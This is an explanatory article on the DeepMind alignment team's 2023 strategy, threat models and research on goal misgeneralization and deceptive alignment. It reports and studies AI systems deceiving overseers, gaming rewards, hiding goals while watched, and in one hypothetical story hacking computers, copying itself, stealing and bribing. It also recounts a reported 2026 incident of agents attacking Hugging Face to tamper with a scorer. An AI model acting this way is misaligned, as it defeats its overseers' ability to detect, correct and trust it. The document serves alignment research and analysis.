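# The DeepMind alignment team's 2023 strategy and theory of change

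## The team, its 2023 documents and the ideas they rely on

DeepMind is a London artificial intelligence laboratory founded in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014. It aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. A small part of its staff works on alignment, which means getting advanced AI systems to do what people want, and in particular not to act knowingly against them. In 2023 some of these researchers explained publicly how they expected AGI to arise, how it could lead to human extinction or a disaster of similar scale, and what research they were doing to prevent that. People in the field call such an account a theory of change, meaning the steps by which a team expects its work to achieve the outcome it wants.

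### Three teams and a merger

Three groups did most of this work in early 2023. Geoffrey Irving led Scalable Alignment, Rohin Shah led Alignment, and Allan Dafoe led Strategy and Governance. In *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, Shah and Irving (2022) said that, roughly, Shah's team comes up with approaches to alignment and Irving's makes them scale. Shah's team therefore ran many small projects at once and used conceptual arguments to judge whether an idea could work in much stronger systems. This is quick but, as they acknowledged, provides less useful feedback from reality. Irving's team took on fewer ideas and tried them on the strongest language models available. It recruited cognitive scientists as well as machine-learning researchers because its methods rely on human judges, whose errors need to be studied.

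Shah and Irving described the Alignment Team as bringing together people whose agendas were so different that nobody would normally expect them to collaborate. The team was united by a rule that every new project needed its own theory of change, explaining how the work would reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe). Among other work, Dafoe's group helped test models for dangerous capabilities and handled dealings with institutions.

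These were small teams. In 2022 one of the researchers counted 20 to 25 full-time staff across Alignment and Scalable Alignment, excluding Dafoe's group. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), an outside survey, put the Alignment Team at about 40. That guess looks high, unless the survey defined the team more broadly. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) reported that the team grew by 39% during 2023, which would bring 20 to 25 people to roughly 28 to 35.

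In a message published on 20 April 2023, chief executive Demis Hassabis told staff that DeepMind and the Brain team from Google Research were joining to form a single unit, Google DeepMind (Google DeepMind, 2023). He gave speed as a main reason, along with closer work on Google's products. The two alignment teams later merged.

### The documents and their standing

The 2023 account comes from two documents that took shape before the merger. One began as a talk by Victoria Krakovna, a senior research scientist on the alignment side, at SERI MATS, a programme where experienced mentors train new alignment researchers. Krakovna and Shah posted the slides with a short commentary. Krakovna posts as Vika on the forum where the team publishes, and her index of the team's posts, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022), dates the post with the slides to 7 March 2023.

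Krakovna and Shah warned that the talk gave the alignment team's views, which DeepMind had not officially endorsed, and that the plan was a work in progress with many details missing. The first title, "DeepMind alignment team's strategy", still led some readers to suppose that the slides held everything the team had thought about or wanted to say. Krakovna and Shah called that title poorly chosen and replaced it with "Some high-level thoughts on the DeepMind alignment team's strategy". They explained that they had wanted to share some of the team's thinking rather than none. A gap in the slides therefore may not be a gap in the team's thinking, though readers also cannot credit the team with arguments it never published.

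*Rohin Shah on DeepMind and trying to fairly hear out both AI doomers and doubters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), the other document, is a three-hour interview for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. It was published on 9 June, but Shah remarks during the recording that the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments "came out yesterday", which places the conversation in late March. The interview therefore reflects the same period as the March slides and doesn't cover how the merger changed the plan. Shah gave his personal opinions throughout and stressed that views within DeepMind differed widely. The interview is useful mainly because he explains at length techniques that the slides only name.

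Neither document describes a programme that the whole staff had agreed to. Shah wrote in 2022 that one could talk about the agendas of particular people on the safety teams, but that there was no single unified agenda. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) gives eight team members' separate, anonymous opinions on a well-known list of arguments that AGI would end in ruin, again with a note that these were not the views of DeepMind. The March slides are best read as two people's overview of projects already under way.

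Later in 2023, outsiders still had little other information. The November *Shallow review* quotes the 2022 hiring post in its entry for Scalable Alignment and the March slides in its entry for the Alignment Team. The reviewers warned that their index probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. The team's own later account is better evidence that the slides reflected real priorities. Krakovna and Shah had named amplified oversight, mechanistic interpretability and capability evaluations as particularly big bets, and *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* lists much the same three as the team's big bets of the previous year and a half.

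### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Krakovna and Shah expected AGI to come from the method that already produced chatbots, so most of their plan assumes some familiarity with it. The method starts with a neural network, a very long calculation whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, engineers feed the network a huge amount of text and have it predict each fragment from the ones before it. After each batch, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. This produces a foundation model such as DeepMind's Chinchilla, a large model trained on broad data that developers then adapt to many tasks.

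After pretraining, a foundation model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably give helpful answers. If a tenant pastes in a lease and asks whether it allows a cat, the model might answer, or it might continue with more questions about leases, because web pages often contain lists of questions. Developers address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to the tenant's question, human raters judge which are good, and the model is trained towards outputs that people rate highly.

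People are far too slow to rate every answer that training requires, so developers usually train another network, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number. In a common version raters compare two answers, A and B, and developers fit the scores so that

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean a coin toss; if A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is about 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant's weights so that its answers score higher. By the end the assistant has learned from a model of the ratings, which were themselves only some people's opinion of which answers were good.

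### Outer and inner alignment

Training in the lease example can go wrong in two different places. First, a rater who is short of time might approve a confident answer that quotes the clause permitting pets but misses the appendix that excludes cats, and training would then reward a wrong answer. Alignment researchers use the term "outer alignment" for the task of preventing this by making the objective that developers actually implement match what they want. When a model exploits a flaw in the objective to score well in a way its designers did not want, it is called specification gaming.

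Even if the raters never make a mistake, the assistant could learn either the goal of giving correct answers or the goal of giving answers that the rater will confirm. Both goals earn the same reward on every training question, and they lead to different behavior only when the assistant later answers someone who cannot check the answer. Inner alignment is the task of making the goal a model actually pursues match the training objective. Goal misgeneralization is the failure in which a model competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though the training signal was correct.

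Shah gave Wiblin and Harris an argument that a correct reward does not settle which goal a network learns. Rewards affect a network only through the gradients, the instructions for changing its weights. If two reward functions would have produced the same gradients on the data the network saw, training with either one yields the same network. Without some further argument, nobody can be confident about which of the two the network is optimising, if it is optimising either. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it establishes only that a good reward does not guarantee a good goal, and leaves open how often training produces a bad one. Shah found that machine-learning researchers tended to agree that they could see no flaw in it and then go back to what they were doing.

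The words "outer" and "inner" cause confusion, as Shah found when he described a hypothetical AI system to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. The system writes changes to computer code and earns reward when programmers accept them. During training, the programmers always judge the changes correctly. After deployment, the system herds people into farms where they spend all day accepting useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. Shah then added that the system had noticed it was in training, and had written good code to win trust while already planning the farms. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment. But the second story only adds detail to the first, so anyone confident in the second answer should not have been confident in the first.

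In January 2023 Shah concluded that the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" work badly for diagnosing failures but better for organising a plan. The plan is to decide what counts as good feedback, build a process that supplies it, and then search for new situations in which the system would still act badly. The March slides use the two terms as headings in this way.

Shah put more weight on what the system knows. Shah and Irving had defined the failure that concerned the Alignment Team as an AI system knowingly acting against the wishes of its designers. In the interview, Shah explained that the designers would object to the system's action if they knew everything the system knows about it, and that the system is aware of this. An assistant that misses the appendix because it reads badly is incompetent but not misaligned in this sense. It is misaligned if it has read the appendix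 and still tells the tenant that the cat is allowed, because tenants give higher ratings to good news. The two failures look alike from outside, and Shah conceded to Wiblin and Harris that there is no easy way to tell which one an experiment has found.

### The plan in outline

The March slides describe alignment as steering training through a space of possible models. In this picture, training by default ends at highly competent models that cause catastrophic harm. The team hoped to find key points along the way, such as when training rewarded deception, and apply a technique there to steer training towards models that are competent and safe.

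Krakovna sorted the work into alignment components and alignment enablers, and she divided the whole field the same way in her Tufts University lecture *Paradigms of AI alignment*. Work on components builds parts of an aligned system, such as better feedback. Work on enablers makes the components easier to get right, mainly by detecting dangerous properties in a model. Irving's team worked mostly on components and the other two teams mostly on enablers. Krakovna and Shah thought their components were similar to OpenAI's, but said they were less confident than OpenAI that components would work by default, so they relied more on enablers.

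Shah and Irving had already given reasons why neither group suffices alone. A model's explanation to its supervisors may be a justification made up after the decision, unless something ties it to the model's real reasoning. A complete record of that reasoning might run to terabytes, which no supervisor can read without help. A model that passes both checks in ordinary use can still fail in rare situations, which only a deliberate search will uncover. That search needs the other two pieces, because without them nobody can say what counts as a failure.

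The table below uses one term that is not in the 2023 documents, amplified oversight, which is the current name for what Krakovna and Shah called scalable oversight. It means helping human judges, often with AI assistance, to evaluate outputs they could not judge well alone. The team explained in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that the work is about the quality of supervision in any single situation, and not necessarily about supervising a very large number of situations.

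Some lines of work were further along than others. One early reader of the slides reasonably objected that "mitigating goal misgeneralization" sounded more like a problem than a piece of research. Work on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly begins to generalise, had taught Shah a lot about deep learning but had not yet brought its full benefit to alignment. The slides also list causal alignment but don't give its purpose, so its place in the table is inferred from its paper, *Discovering Agents*. Krakovna's project, explaining alignment to colleagues elsewhere in DeepMind, falls outside both groups.

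| Group | Purpose | Work in early 2023 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Outer alignment | Amplified oversight: Sparrow, a dialogue agent, and debate, in which AI agents argue before a human judge | Geoffrey Irving |
| Components | Outer alignment | Process-based feedback: judging how a model reaches a result, not only the result | Geoffrey Irving |
| Components | Inner alignment | Mitigating goal misgeneralization | Rohin Shah |
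| Components | Inner alignment | Red-teaming: searching on purpose for inputs that make a model fail | Geoffrey Irving |
| Enablers | Detect misaligned reasoning | Mechanistic interpretability: explaining behaviour by the computations that a network's weights carry out | Vladimir Mikulik |
| Enablers | Detect misaligned reasoning | Cross-examination and other checks that a model's answers are consistent | None given |
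| Enablers | Detect capability transitions | Dangerous capability evaluations: tests of whether a model could do serious harm if it, or its user, tried | Mary Phuong, with other laboratories; also Allan Dafoe's group |
| Enablers | Detect capability transitions | Predicting abrupt changes during training, such as grokking | None given |
| Enablers | Detect goal-directedness | Causal alignment: using cause and effect to define what an agent is | Tom Everitt |

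## Describing how AGI would arise and go wrong

The plan to steer training away from dangerous models depends on some account of how training would produce one. Alignment researchers call such an account a threat model. Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* divides it into a development model, which describes how people build AGI, and a risk model, which describes how that AGI leads to an existential catastrophe.

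Shah argued that researchers need both a development model, which describes how AGI would arise, and a risk model, which describes how it would cause a catastrophe. The utility maximizer is an imagined system that scores every outcome and chooses the plan it expects to score best. Its risk model is clear, because power, survival and resources help with almost any plan. The risk model also suggests solutions, such as limiting how hard the system optimises or having it learn its goal from human behaviour. But the utility maximizer came with no development model, and Shah gave no estimate of how likely AGI was to fit the description. Language models were a plausible route to AGI, but they lacked a risk model, so Shah could not say which solutions would help.

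Shah's own threat model describes both how AGI would arise and how it would go wrong. Neural networks trained on many kinds of task develop general skills. Then the world changes, for example because a pandemic begins. The AI system uses its general reasoning to adapt and continues to have a large effect, but it no longer does what people want. This model suggests fairly specific remedies. Developers could train on the right objective, inspect the network to see whether it has learned the right concept, or search deliberately for situations in which it generalises badly. They could also choose data and architectures that favour good generalisation, and have the system fall back on a safe policy when it meets something unfamiliar. He thought AGI would more likely than not come from networks of this kind, though he called that debatable and said the field still lacked compelling threat models.

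In 2022 he and several colleagues worked on filling the gap. They assessed other people's accounts in *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) to help generate and rank alignment projects. In a companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022), they described a threat model that their group as a whole found plausible. They reached it by supposing that misaligned AI does cause an existential catastrophe and asking how that most likely happened. Someone can therefore accept the threat model and still think a catastrophe is unlikely.

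### The system they expected

Krakovna and Shah kept the group's development model in their March 2023 slides. They expected AGI to arise as a scaled-up foundation model fine-tuned with RLHF. They thought this would not take many more fundamental innovations, though probably a few.

The team also thought it plausible that such a system would be goal-directed, meaning that it would behave coherently towards a goal in situations it had not met before. This is a weaker assumption than that the system would maximize utility, because a goal-directed system need not pursue its goal in every situation or weigh up all possible outcomes.

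They expected that the system would also, at some point, develop situational awareness, a coherent understanding of its own place in the world, such as that it is running on a computer and that human designers are training it. The risk model requires that the system use such facts when it chooses how to act. This is harder to test for than whether it can recite them, which a chatbot can do without the facts affecting its behavior.

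The slides place the danger mainly in RLHF rather than pretraining. Planning ahead is of limited use for predicting the next token but helps more with fine-tuning tasks, and RLHF tends to make models more goal-directed. In 2022, Kenton and colleagues had suggested this only as a possibility. They also guessed that a scratchpad, where a model can keep notes and plans, might make deceptive behaviour appear sooner. Developers have since made something similar standard in models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

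### Two routes to a wrong goal

The group's risk model begins with a system whose goal differs from the one its designers intended. They attributed this to both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, but slightly more to goal misgeneralization.

A 2017 DeepMind robotics experiment is a simple example of specification gaming. The researchers wanted a simulated arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raised the underside and earned the reward without any stacking.

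Kenton and colleagues count a failure as specification gaming only if the training data contained bad feedback. They define feedback as good if it rewards exactly those outputs that a competent and well-motivated AI would choose. They admit that, awkwardly, a single bad rating among a huge number of good ones is enough for a failure to count as specification gaming, even if that rating made no difference. Their definition of good feedback also doesn't depend on the AI's motives, so feedback that rewards a misaligned system for behaving well to hide its intentions still counts as good.

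Goal misgeneralization can happen even when every rating is right. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player dodges enemies and collects a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the game and then moved the coin. The agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was correct, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. The paper also notes that both failures can occur in one system, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises it badly.

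*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that covers any learning system. Two settings of a network's weights can do equally well on the training data and yet behave differently on new data. Which one training finds depends partly on luck, such as the random starting weights, and partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others. So far this describes every kind of misgeneralization, including a model that simply breaks.

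They counted the failure as one of goals only if the model met three further conditions in the new situation. It had to be capable of the intended task, which they provisionally took to mean that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour also had to be inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other goal. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or have any desire to reach it.

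A small example with flights shows how little the training data may settle. An assistant scores each flight as

score = a × cost + b × stops + c × night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a daytime one, and it searches for weights a, b and c that reproduce the past choices of its user, Alice. On one occasion Alice took a non-stop night flight with a cost of 7. She passed over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop daytime flight at 8. Her real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so the three flights score −10, −12 and −13 and the first one wins. But weights of 1, −5 and 2 give scores of 9, 1 and 3, and the first one wins again. Both sets of weights also predict her other recorded choice. Alice's dislike of stops is enough to explain everything she did, so the assistant has no way to tell that she dislikes high prices and night flights too. With the second set of weights it goes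 on to book her the worst flight on a new list.

Better generalisation can make matters worse when a model competently pursues the wrong goal, though engineers normally treat it as a cure for a model that breaks. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans with two learned parts, a model of how the world responds to its actions and a model of what is rewarding. If the model of what is rewarding is systematically biased, improving the model of the world makes the system better at reaching the wrong goal.

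### The 2022 experiments

Shah and colleagues wanted to show that goal misgeneralization happens in working systems. In one example, which nobody had set out to create, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It received positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and negative reward for visiting an incorrect one. During training, an expert bot sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent could still observe its rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake, but it kept following and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

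The researchers also turned the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which they classed as an ordinary capability failure. The stuck agent earned roughly zero reward, while the agent that followed the anti-expert accumulated negative reward.

Two other experiments used small, custom-built grid worlds. In one, an agent earned a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. When they ran it for 200 steps, it destroyed the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained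 on 200-step episodes.

The other grid world contained trees, and the agent earned reward by chopping them down. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, so the best policy was to hold off when they became scarce. This agent learned continuously, with no separate test phase. While it was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward, so it learned to chop fast. It usually cleared the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover. This example is the closest to the team's worry about AGI because the agent changed its own circumstances by becoming competent.

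A fourth experiment used no reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each sample, the computer asked for the values of exactly two variables and then answered. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three variables. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once it knew all the variables. It had learned the goal of asking at least one question first.

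These results show that the failure is real, but they give little idea of how common it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledged this, since they had designed many of the examples to go wrong. Their repeat of the CoinRun experiment is also partly good news, because a little variety in training fixed the problem. An agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it appeared.

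Developers have to know which training conditions to vary, however. Shah and colleagues imagined an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. If it has learned to book restaurants rather than arrange what Alice prefers, it may keep booking them during the pandemic. In their invented dialogue, it persuades her to go by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Countless conditions stay the same throughout any training period, such as the absence of a major world war, and developers can't vary them all.

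### One bad answer with two possible causes

The cause is unclear in the case of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice, including switching bar codes and bribing an employee. GPT-3, the model before fine-tuning, only continued the prompt with more questions, including how to get away with murder.

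Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization. If the fine-tuning data consisted mostly of innocent questions, then "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful" would have earned the same ratings, and the model happened to learn the simpler aim. The problem would then be the data's lack of variety rather than the ratings. OpenAI would need to add harmful questions and rate refusals more highly. Rewriting the instructions to raters would not help by itself, because the data would still contain hardly any questions to which the new instructions applied.

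But OpenAI had told its raters during training to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. A rater who followed that instruction might well have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the failure was specification gaming. If so, adding harmful questions under the old instructions would collect more ratings in favour of harmful answers and make the behaviour worse, so OpenAI would first have to correct the ratings.

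One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on harmful questions had probably been quite noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and some not. Shah and colleagues did not decide how to classify the case. Under the definition in *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a single bad rating is enough for specification gaming, so the noisy ratings would put the case in that category, even though the lack of variety might have mattered more. Examining the ratings is therefore more useful for choosing a remedy than knowing the category.

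### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

None of these systems could have caused large-scale harm. The team's risk model requires what Kenton and colleagues call a misaligned consequentialist. A consequentialist evaluates the outcomes of possible plans against some measure and chooses the plan that does best. It is misaligned if its designers did not intend that measure as its goal. Such a system has a reason to seek power whatever its goal, since power gives it more ways to reach it.

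The group thought deceptive alignment could keep designers from noticing that a model is misaligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves well because it understands that people are training or watching it. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two hypothetical systems, both very knowledgeable and intelligent. One does its task as intended, while the other has some undesired goal and knows that its designers may shut it down if it acts badly. Both behave identically during training, so even perfect feedback can't favour the first over the second.

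They also told a fuller version of Shah's story about the system that earns reward when programmers accept its code. This model has learned to pursue people clicking the "merge" button that accepts a change, and for a long time the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. The model also has internet access, and from reading it comes to understand that it is a neural network and that researchers monitor it and would shut it down after any catastrophic behaviour.

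With that understanding, the system finds a better plan. Once it is confident that nobody will notice, it hacks other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars, and bribes people to merge its changes regardless of what they contain. A more ambitious system might wait until it had the technology to take over the world.

Shah and colleagues thought this story quite implausible, and said only that they knew of no concrete technical reason to rule it out. It is useful because it shows how the parts fit together. The wrong goal does no harm until the model understands its situation. That understanding makes the new plan possible and also gives the model a reason to hide.

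The last part of the risk model concerns people. Krakovna and Shah feared that decision-makers might not understand the risk in time, because society would respond inadequately to "warning shots" (early signs that models had begun to plan, understand their situation or deceive). Kenton and colleagues added that it might be unclear who actually controlled AI development. The 2023 slides also say that deception could go unnoticed because interpretability is hard.

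The group's threat model was not unusual. Of the published accounts that Kenton and colleagues classified, five combined specification gaming and goal misgeneralization with a power-seeking system, and each would still hold with only one of those first two causes. The account closest to the group's own was by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk. The group acknowledged that it had paid much less attention to disasters that arise from complicated interactions among many AI systems that society depends on and cannot easily switch off. It found no published account that traced such a disaster to goal misgeneralization.

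### Eight opinions on the case for ruin

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a list of 43 arguments that AGI would, by default, kill everyone. The eight team members rated each argument on a scale from agree to disagree. Their summary lists nine arguments with the most agreement, four with the most disagreement and sixteen that divided the team. The other fourteen fell in between.

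The team largely accepted Yudkowsky's description of the problem. The nine claims it largely accepted included that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that abilities developers train into a system carry over to tasks they never wanted it to do, and that training a system on even a very simple objective does not make it pursue that objective. The four claims it mostly rejected were about how to respond to the problem, and included that a world that survives would already have a plan, and that people who can't notice fatal difficulties unprompted can't learn to.

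The sharpest disagreement was over the "pivotal act", a drastic action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky held that somebody would have to align an AGI well enough to carry one out. Of the five people who commented, two disagreed, two called the claim unclear, and one mostly agreed but disliked the suggestion of a single fast move. Several thought people could end the period of acute risk by cooperating, perhaps with help from narrower AI.

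Four people commented on the argument that watching an AI's behaviour can't establish facts the AI might want to hide. Three agreed, though one of them added that interpretability tools let researchers look at more than behaviour. The fourth said it depended on the system's situational awareness. On a related argument, one person objected that Yudkowsky wrote as if training would definitely produce a deceptive model rather than an aligned one, when it was unclear which it would produce.

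The rating scale couldn't record that people often agreed with an argument as stated but thought its implications were less severe than Yudkowsky did. Some people also rated the original arguments, while others rated one-sentence summaries. In the March slides, Krakovna and Shah gave their plan's positions on the same list of arguments, noting that these differed somewhat from the average opinion in the survey. The table compares the plan's positions with the survey ratings. "Corrigible" describes a system that lets people correct it or shut it down.

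| Argument | Survey of eight, 2022 | March 2023 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities carry over beyond what developers wanted | Among the most agreed | Agree |
| Training on the right objective does not give the right inner goal | Among the most agreed | Agree; a major issue |
| Corrigibility goes against the nature of goal-seeking systems | Among the most agreed | Agree, but don't think it unsolvable |
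| Capabilities generalise further than alignment | Divided | Possibly |
| The world can't cooperate to avoid AGI | Divided | Disagree; cooperation to avoid or slow it is not impossible |
| No output that people can check is powerful enough to save the world | Divided | Expect some trade-off between power and understandability, but no fundamental obstacle |
| Somebody must carry out a pivotal act | Among the most rejected | Disagree, though the period of acute risk must end somehow |

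The plan depends heavily on the team's positions in the last few rows. If no checkable output were powerful enough to help and nobody could slow down, human oversight and early warnings for decision-makers would be largely wasted effort.

### Later evidence on deception and ambition

Looking back at these posts in December 2023, Krakovna still endorsed the threat model in *Clarifying AI X-risk* and often used it in talks. She remained unsure how likely deceptive alignment was compared with other ways AI could cause a disaster, and especially whether language models would become goal-directed enough for it. The best language models seemed to her to do surprisingly little consequentialist planning for their level of ability. Their capacity for deception and manipulation also lagged a bit behind their usefulness for alignment work, such as writing critiques, though she warned that this could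 change. Progress on AI governance during the year had made her somewhat more hopeful about global cooperation.

She also compared the threat model with the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's capabilities suddenly generalise very widely and existing alignment techniques stop working. Both include the claims that capabilities generalise far and that people fail to intervene. The team's model doesn't require the generalisation to be sudden, but it probably does require alignment techniques to fail in some weaker way, since otherwise it would be hard for deceptive alignment to arise.

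Shah went further in an interview recorded in December 2025, by which time he led AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. He said he knew of no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. He thought it possible, perhaps even likely, that developers would accidentally train a model to deceive them. But he expected them to run reinforcement learning on tasks that lasted at most a week or a month, and he argued that the default prediction for such a system is that it learns to grab whatever reward it can get by the end of the task. Taking over the world would be worthwhile only for a system with much longer-range goals. Deception learned on short tasks might generalise into such goals, and because Shah had no argument to rule this out, he considered the danger plausible enough to justify his job.

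He had looked into reported examples of models scheming and found most of them unlike the competent system with an ambitious misaligned goal that he feared. In some, the model seemed to be playing an evil AI from science fiction, and not very competently. In others, it was protecting a value its developers might have approved of, such as not helping with something harmful. The good behaviour of current models didn't reassure him much either, because they were not yet capable enough to raise the problems that had originally worried him.

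This is consistent with the 2022 threat model, which describes the most likely path to a catastrophe but doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The emphasis is different, though. In 2022 the doubtful step was whether a model would hide its goal, while Shah's argument is about whether the goal would be big enough to be worth hiding for long.

The best reply uses Shah's own 2023 argument that training can't distinguish between two goals that would have led to the same changes in the network. Suppose one model's only goal is a high score at the end of the week. Another has a goal that reaches years ahead, and it scores well this week to avoid being retrained. Both behave the same way all week, so training on a week-long task doesn't favor the first. Developers will also want to use systems trained on week-long tasks for year-long projects. If the training works as they hope, these systems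 will learn from shorter tasks how to pursue an aim for a year, and they may then apply that ability to an aim the developers did not choose.

This is a good reason to doubt that short tasks are a safeguard, but it doesn't show that long-range ambition is the more likely result. The second model has to work out repeatedly why good behaviour now serves a distant goal, and training may well favour the model that skips this step. The grid-world agent that trained for 25 steps and collected shields for 200 only weakly supports the reply, since an agent that always grabs the nearest shield would do the same without planning ahead.

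The best-known incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fits Shah's description of motives fairly well. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported for METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research that the agents most often took part to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. They were interested in the score for a task and showed no sign of wanting to rule the world, yet they still went after another company's computers. Short-range goals make a deliberate takeover less likely, but agents that have them can still do a lot of damage.

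Task length, like the absence of a pandemic, is a condition that training may hold fixed. In 2022 Shah and colleagues asked for experiments to estimate how often changing such a condition exposes a wrong goal. Researchers could test task length by training agents on tasks of a day or a week, then giving them much longer tasks and looking for cases where they sacrifice immediate reward for a benefit that comes only after the task ends.

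## Planning for gradual progress and learning from current systems

Experiments on task length, or on any other condition that training holds fixed, are useful only if developers run them before they have a system that could defeat them. The 2023 strategy depends on this order. Krakovna and Shah expected to study models capable enough to show early signs of dangerous behaviour but too weak to get away with it, and to apply what they learned before anyone trained something stronger.

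### Steering a model during training

Krakovna and Shah illustrated their approach with a map of possible models, where each point is one setting of a network's weights. Red areas hold models that are highly competent and cause catastrophic harm, and blue areas hold models that are just as competent and don't. The rest is grey, including the starting point, because a network with random weights isn't competent at anything. Training moves the model across the map in small steps and by default ends in a red area, so the team wanted to find the point where it could still redirect training towards a blue one.

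The assistant that reads leases could reach such a point. Suppose it has read the appendix that excludes cats, tells the tenant that the cat is allowed, and gets a high rating. Training makes that kind of answer slightly more likely. If developers notice, perhaps because a second model points the rater to the appendix, they can correct the rating and resume training from a copy of the weights saved before the mistake. If nobody notices, the assistant gets more practice at telling which claims a rater won't check. Developers then have more to undo later, and the problem is also harder to spot.

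This requires progress to be gradual within a training run. If a model learned to deceive and to hide it in the same few steps, no saved copy would show clumsy deception. Progress also needs to be gradual from one model to the next, because researchers learn much of what they know by spending months studying a finished model. If its successor works very differently, those lessons may not apply to it.

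A reader of the March post asked what would keep an aligned model in the blue area if it was competent, goal-directed and aware of its situation. The answer was that an aligned model would have its own incentive to preserve its goals but would need some help from people to apply them correctly in new situations. People would therefore still have work to do after a model reached the blue area.

### The five hopes

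Krakovna and Shah listed five "general hopes" behind the plan. The right-hand column lists what must be true for each hope to support the plan.

| Hope in the March post | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The most harmful outcomes happen when the AI "knows" it is doing something people don't want, so safeguards can target that case | The knowledge leaves a trace that developers can find, and honest mistakes are a smaller danger |
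| Techniques don't have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence, because they act while training is still in the grey area | Warning signs appear while the model is too weak to defeat the techniques, and a correction made then lasts |
| The game is skewed in the developers' favour: they can restart, inspect and change the model's beliefs and goals, and choose all its data | Developers can tell when to restart and are willing to pay for it |
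| Interpretability is hard but not impossible | Researchers make it work in time, on models of the size in use |
| Researchers can train models against their own techniques to see whether the models deceive them, and show the results to decision-makers | Deception that researchers produce on purpose resembles deception that arises by accident, and decision-makers respond to it |

One published critic liked much of the plan but found this list its most worrying part. It contained many hopes that the critic didn't expect to come true in full, and the critic asked whether they were really assumptions. A team member, writing personally, replied that most were clearly true statements that should make people more hopeful.

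On the first hope, the critic doubted that an AI's knowledge of wrongdoing would be a reliable check, since a strong enough system might convince itself or its overseers that its actions were fine. The team member answered that looking for ways to do this was already the behavior to detect and stop. The team member claimed only that there is a fact to find, and admitted that developers might fail to find it.

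The two agreed more about the developers' advantages. A company can't edit its employees' brains or observe what they would do in situations that never happen, but it can do something similar with a model. The team member also conceded that interpretability might not be ready in time. On the fifth hope, the critic accepted that researchers had already trained models against their techniques, but thought the hope also implied that the techniques would detect deception when it mattered.

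They disagreed mainly about the grey area. The team member thought it was wrong to call the second hope an assumption, because it describes how the plan is meant to work. The critic replied that the plan then assumes that a solution for the grey area is enough, and the team member accepted that this was equivalent. The team member believed that catching more early examples of deception makes it appreciably more likely that training never reaches a red area, and wanted to hear objections that didn't start by assuming a superintelligence already exists. Yudkowsky had offered some, but the team member hadn't found them convincing.

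The critic is right that this is an assumption, and the plan fails if it is false. But imagining how a superintelligence would defeat a technique doesn't refute the assumption. The useful objection is that a correction might remove only the deception that developers can see, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

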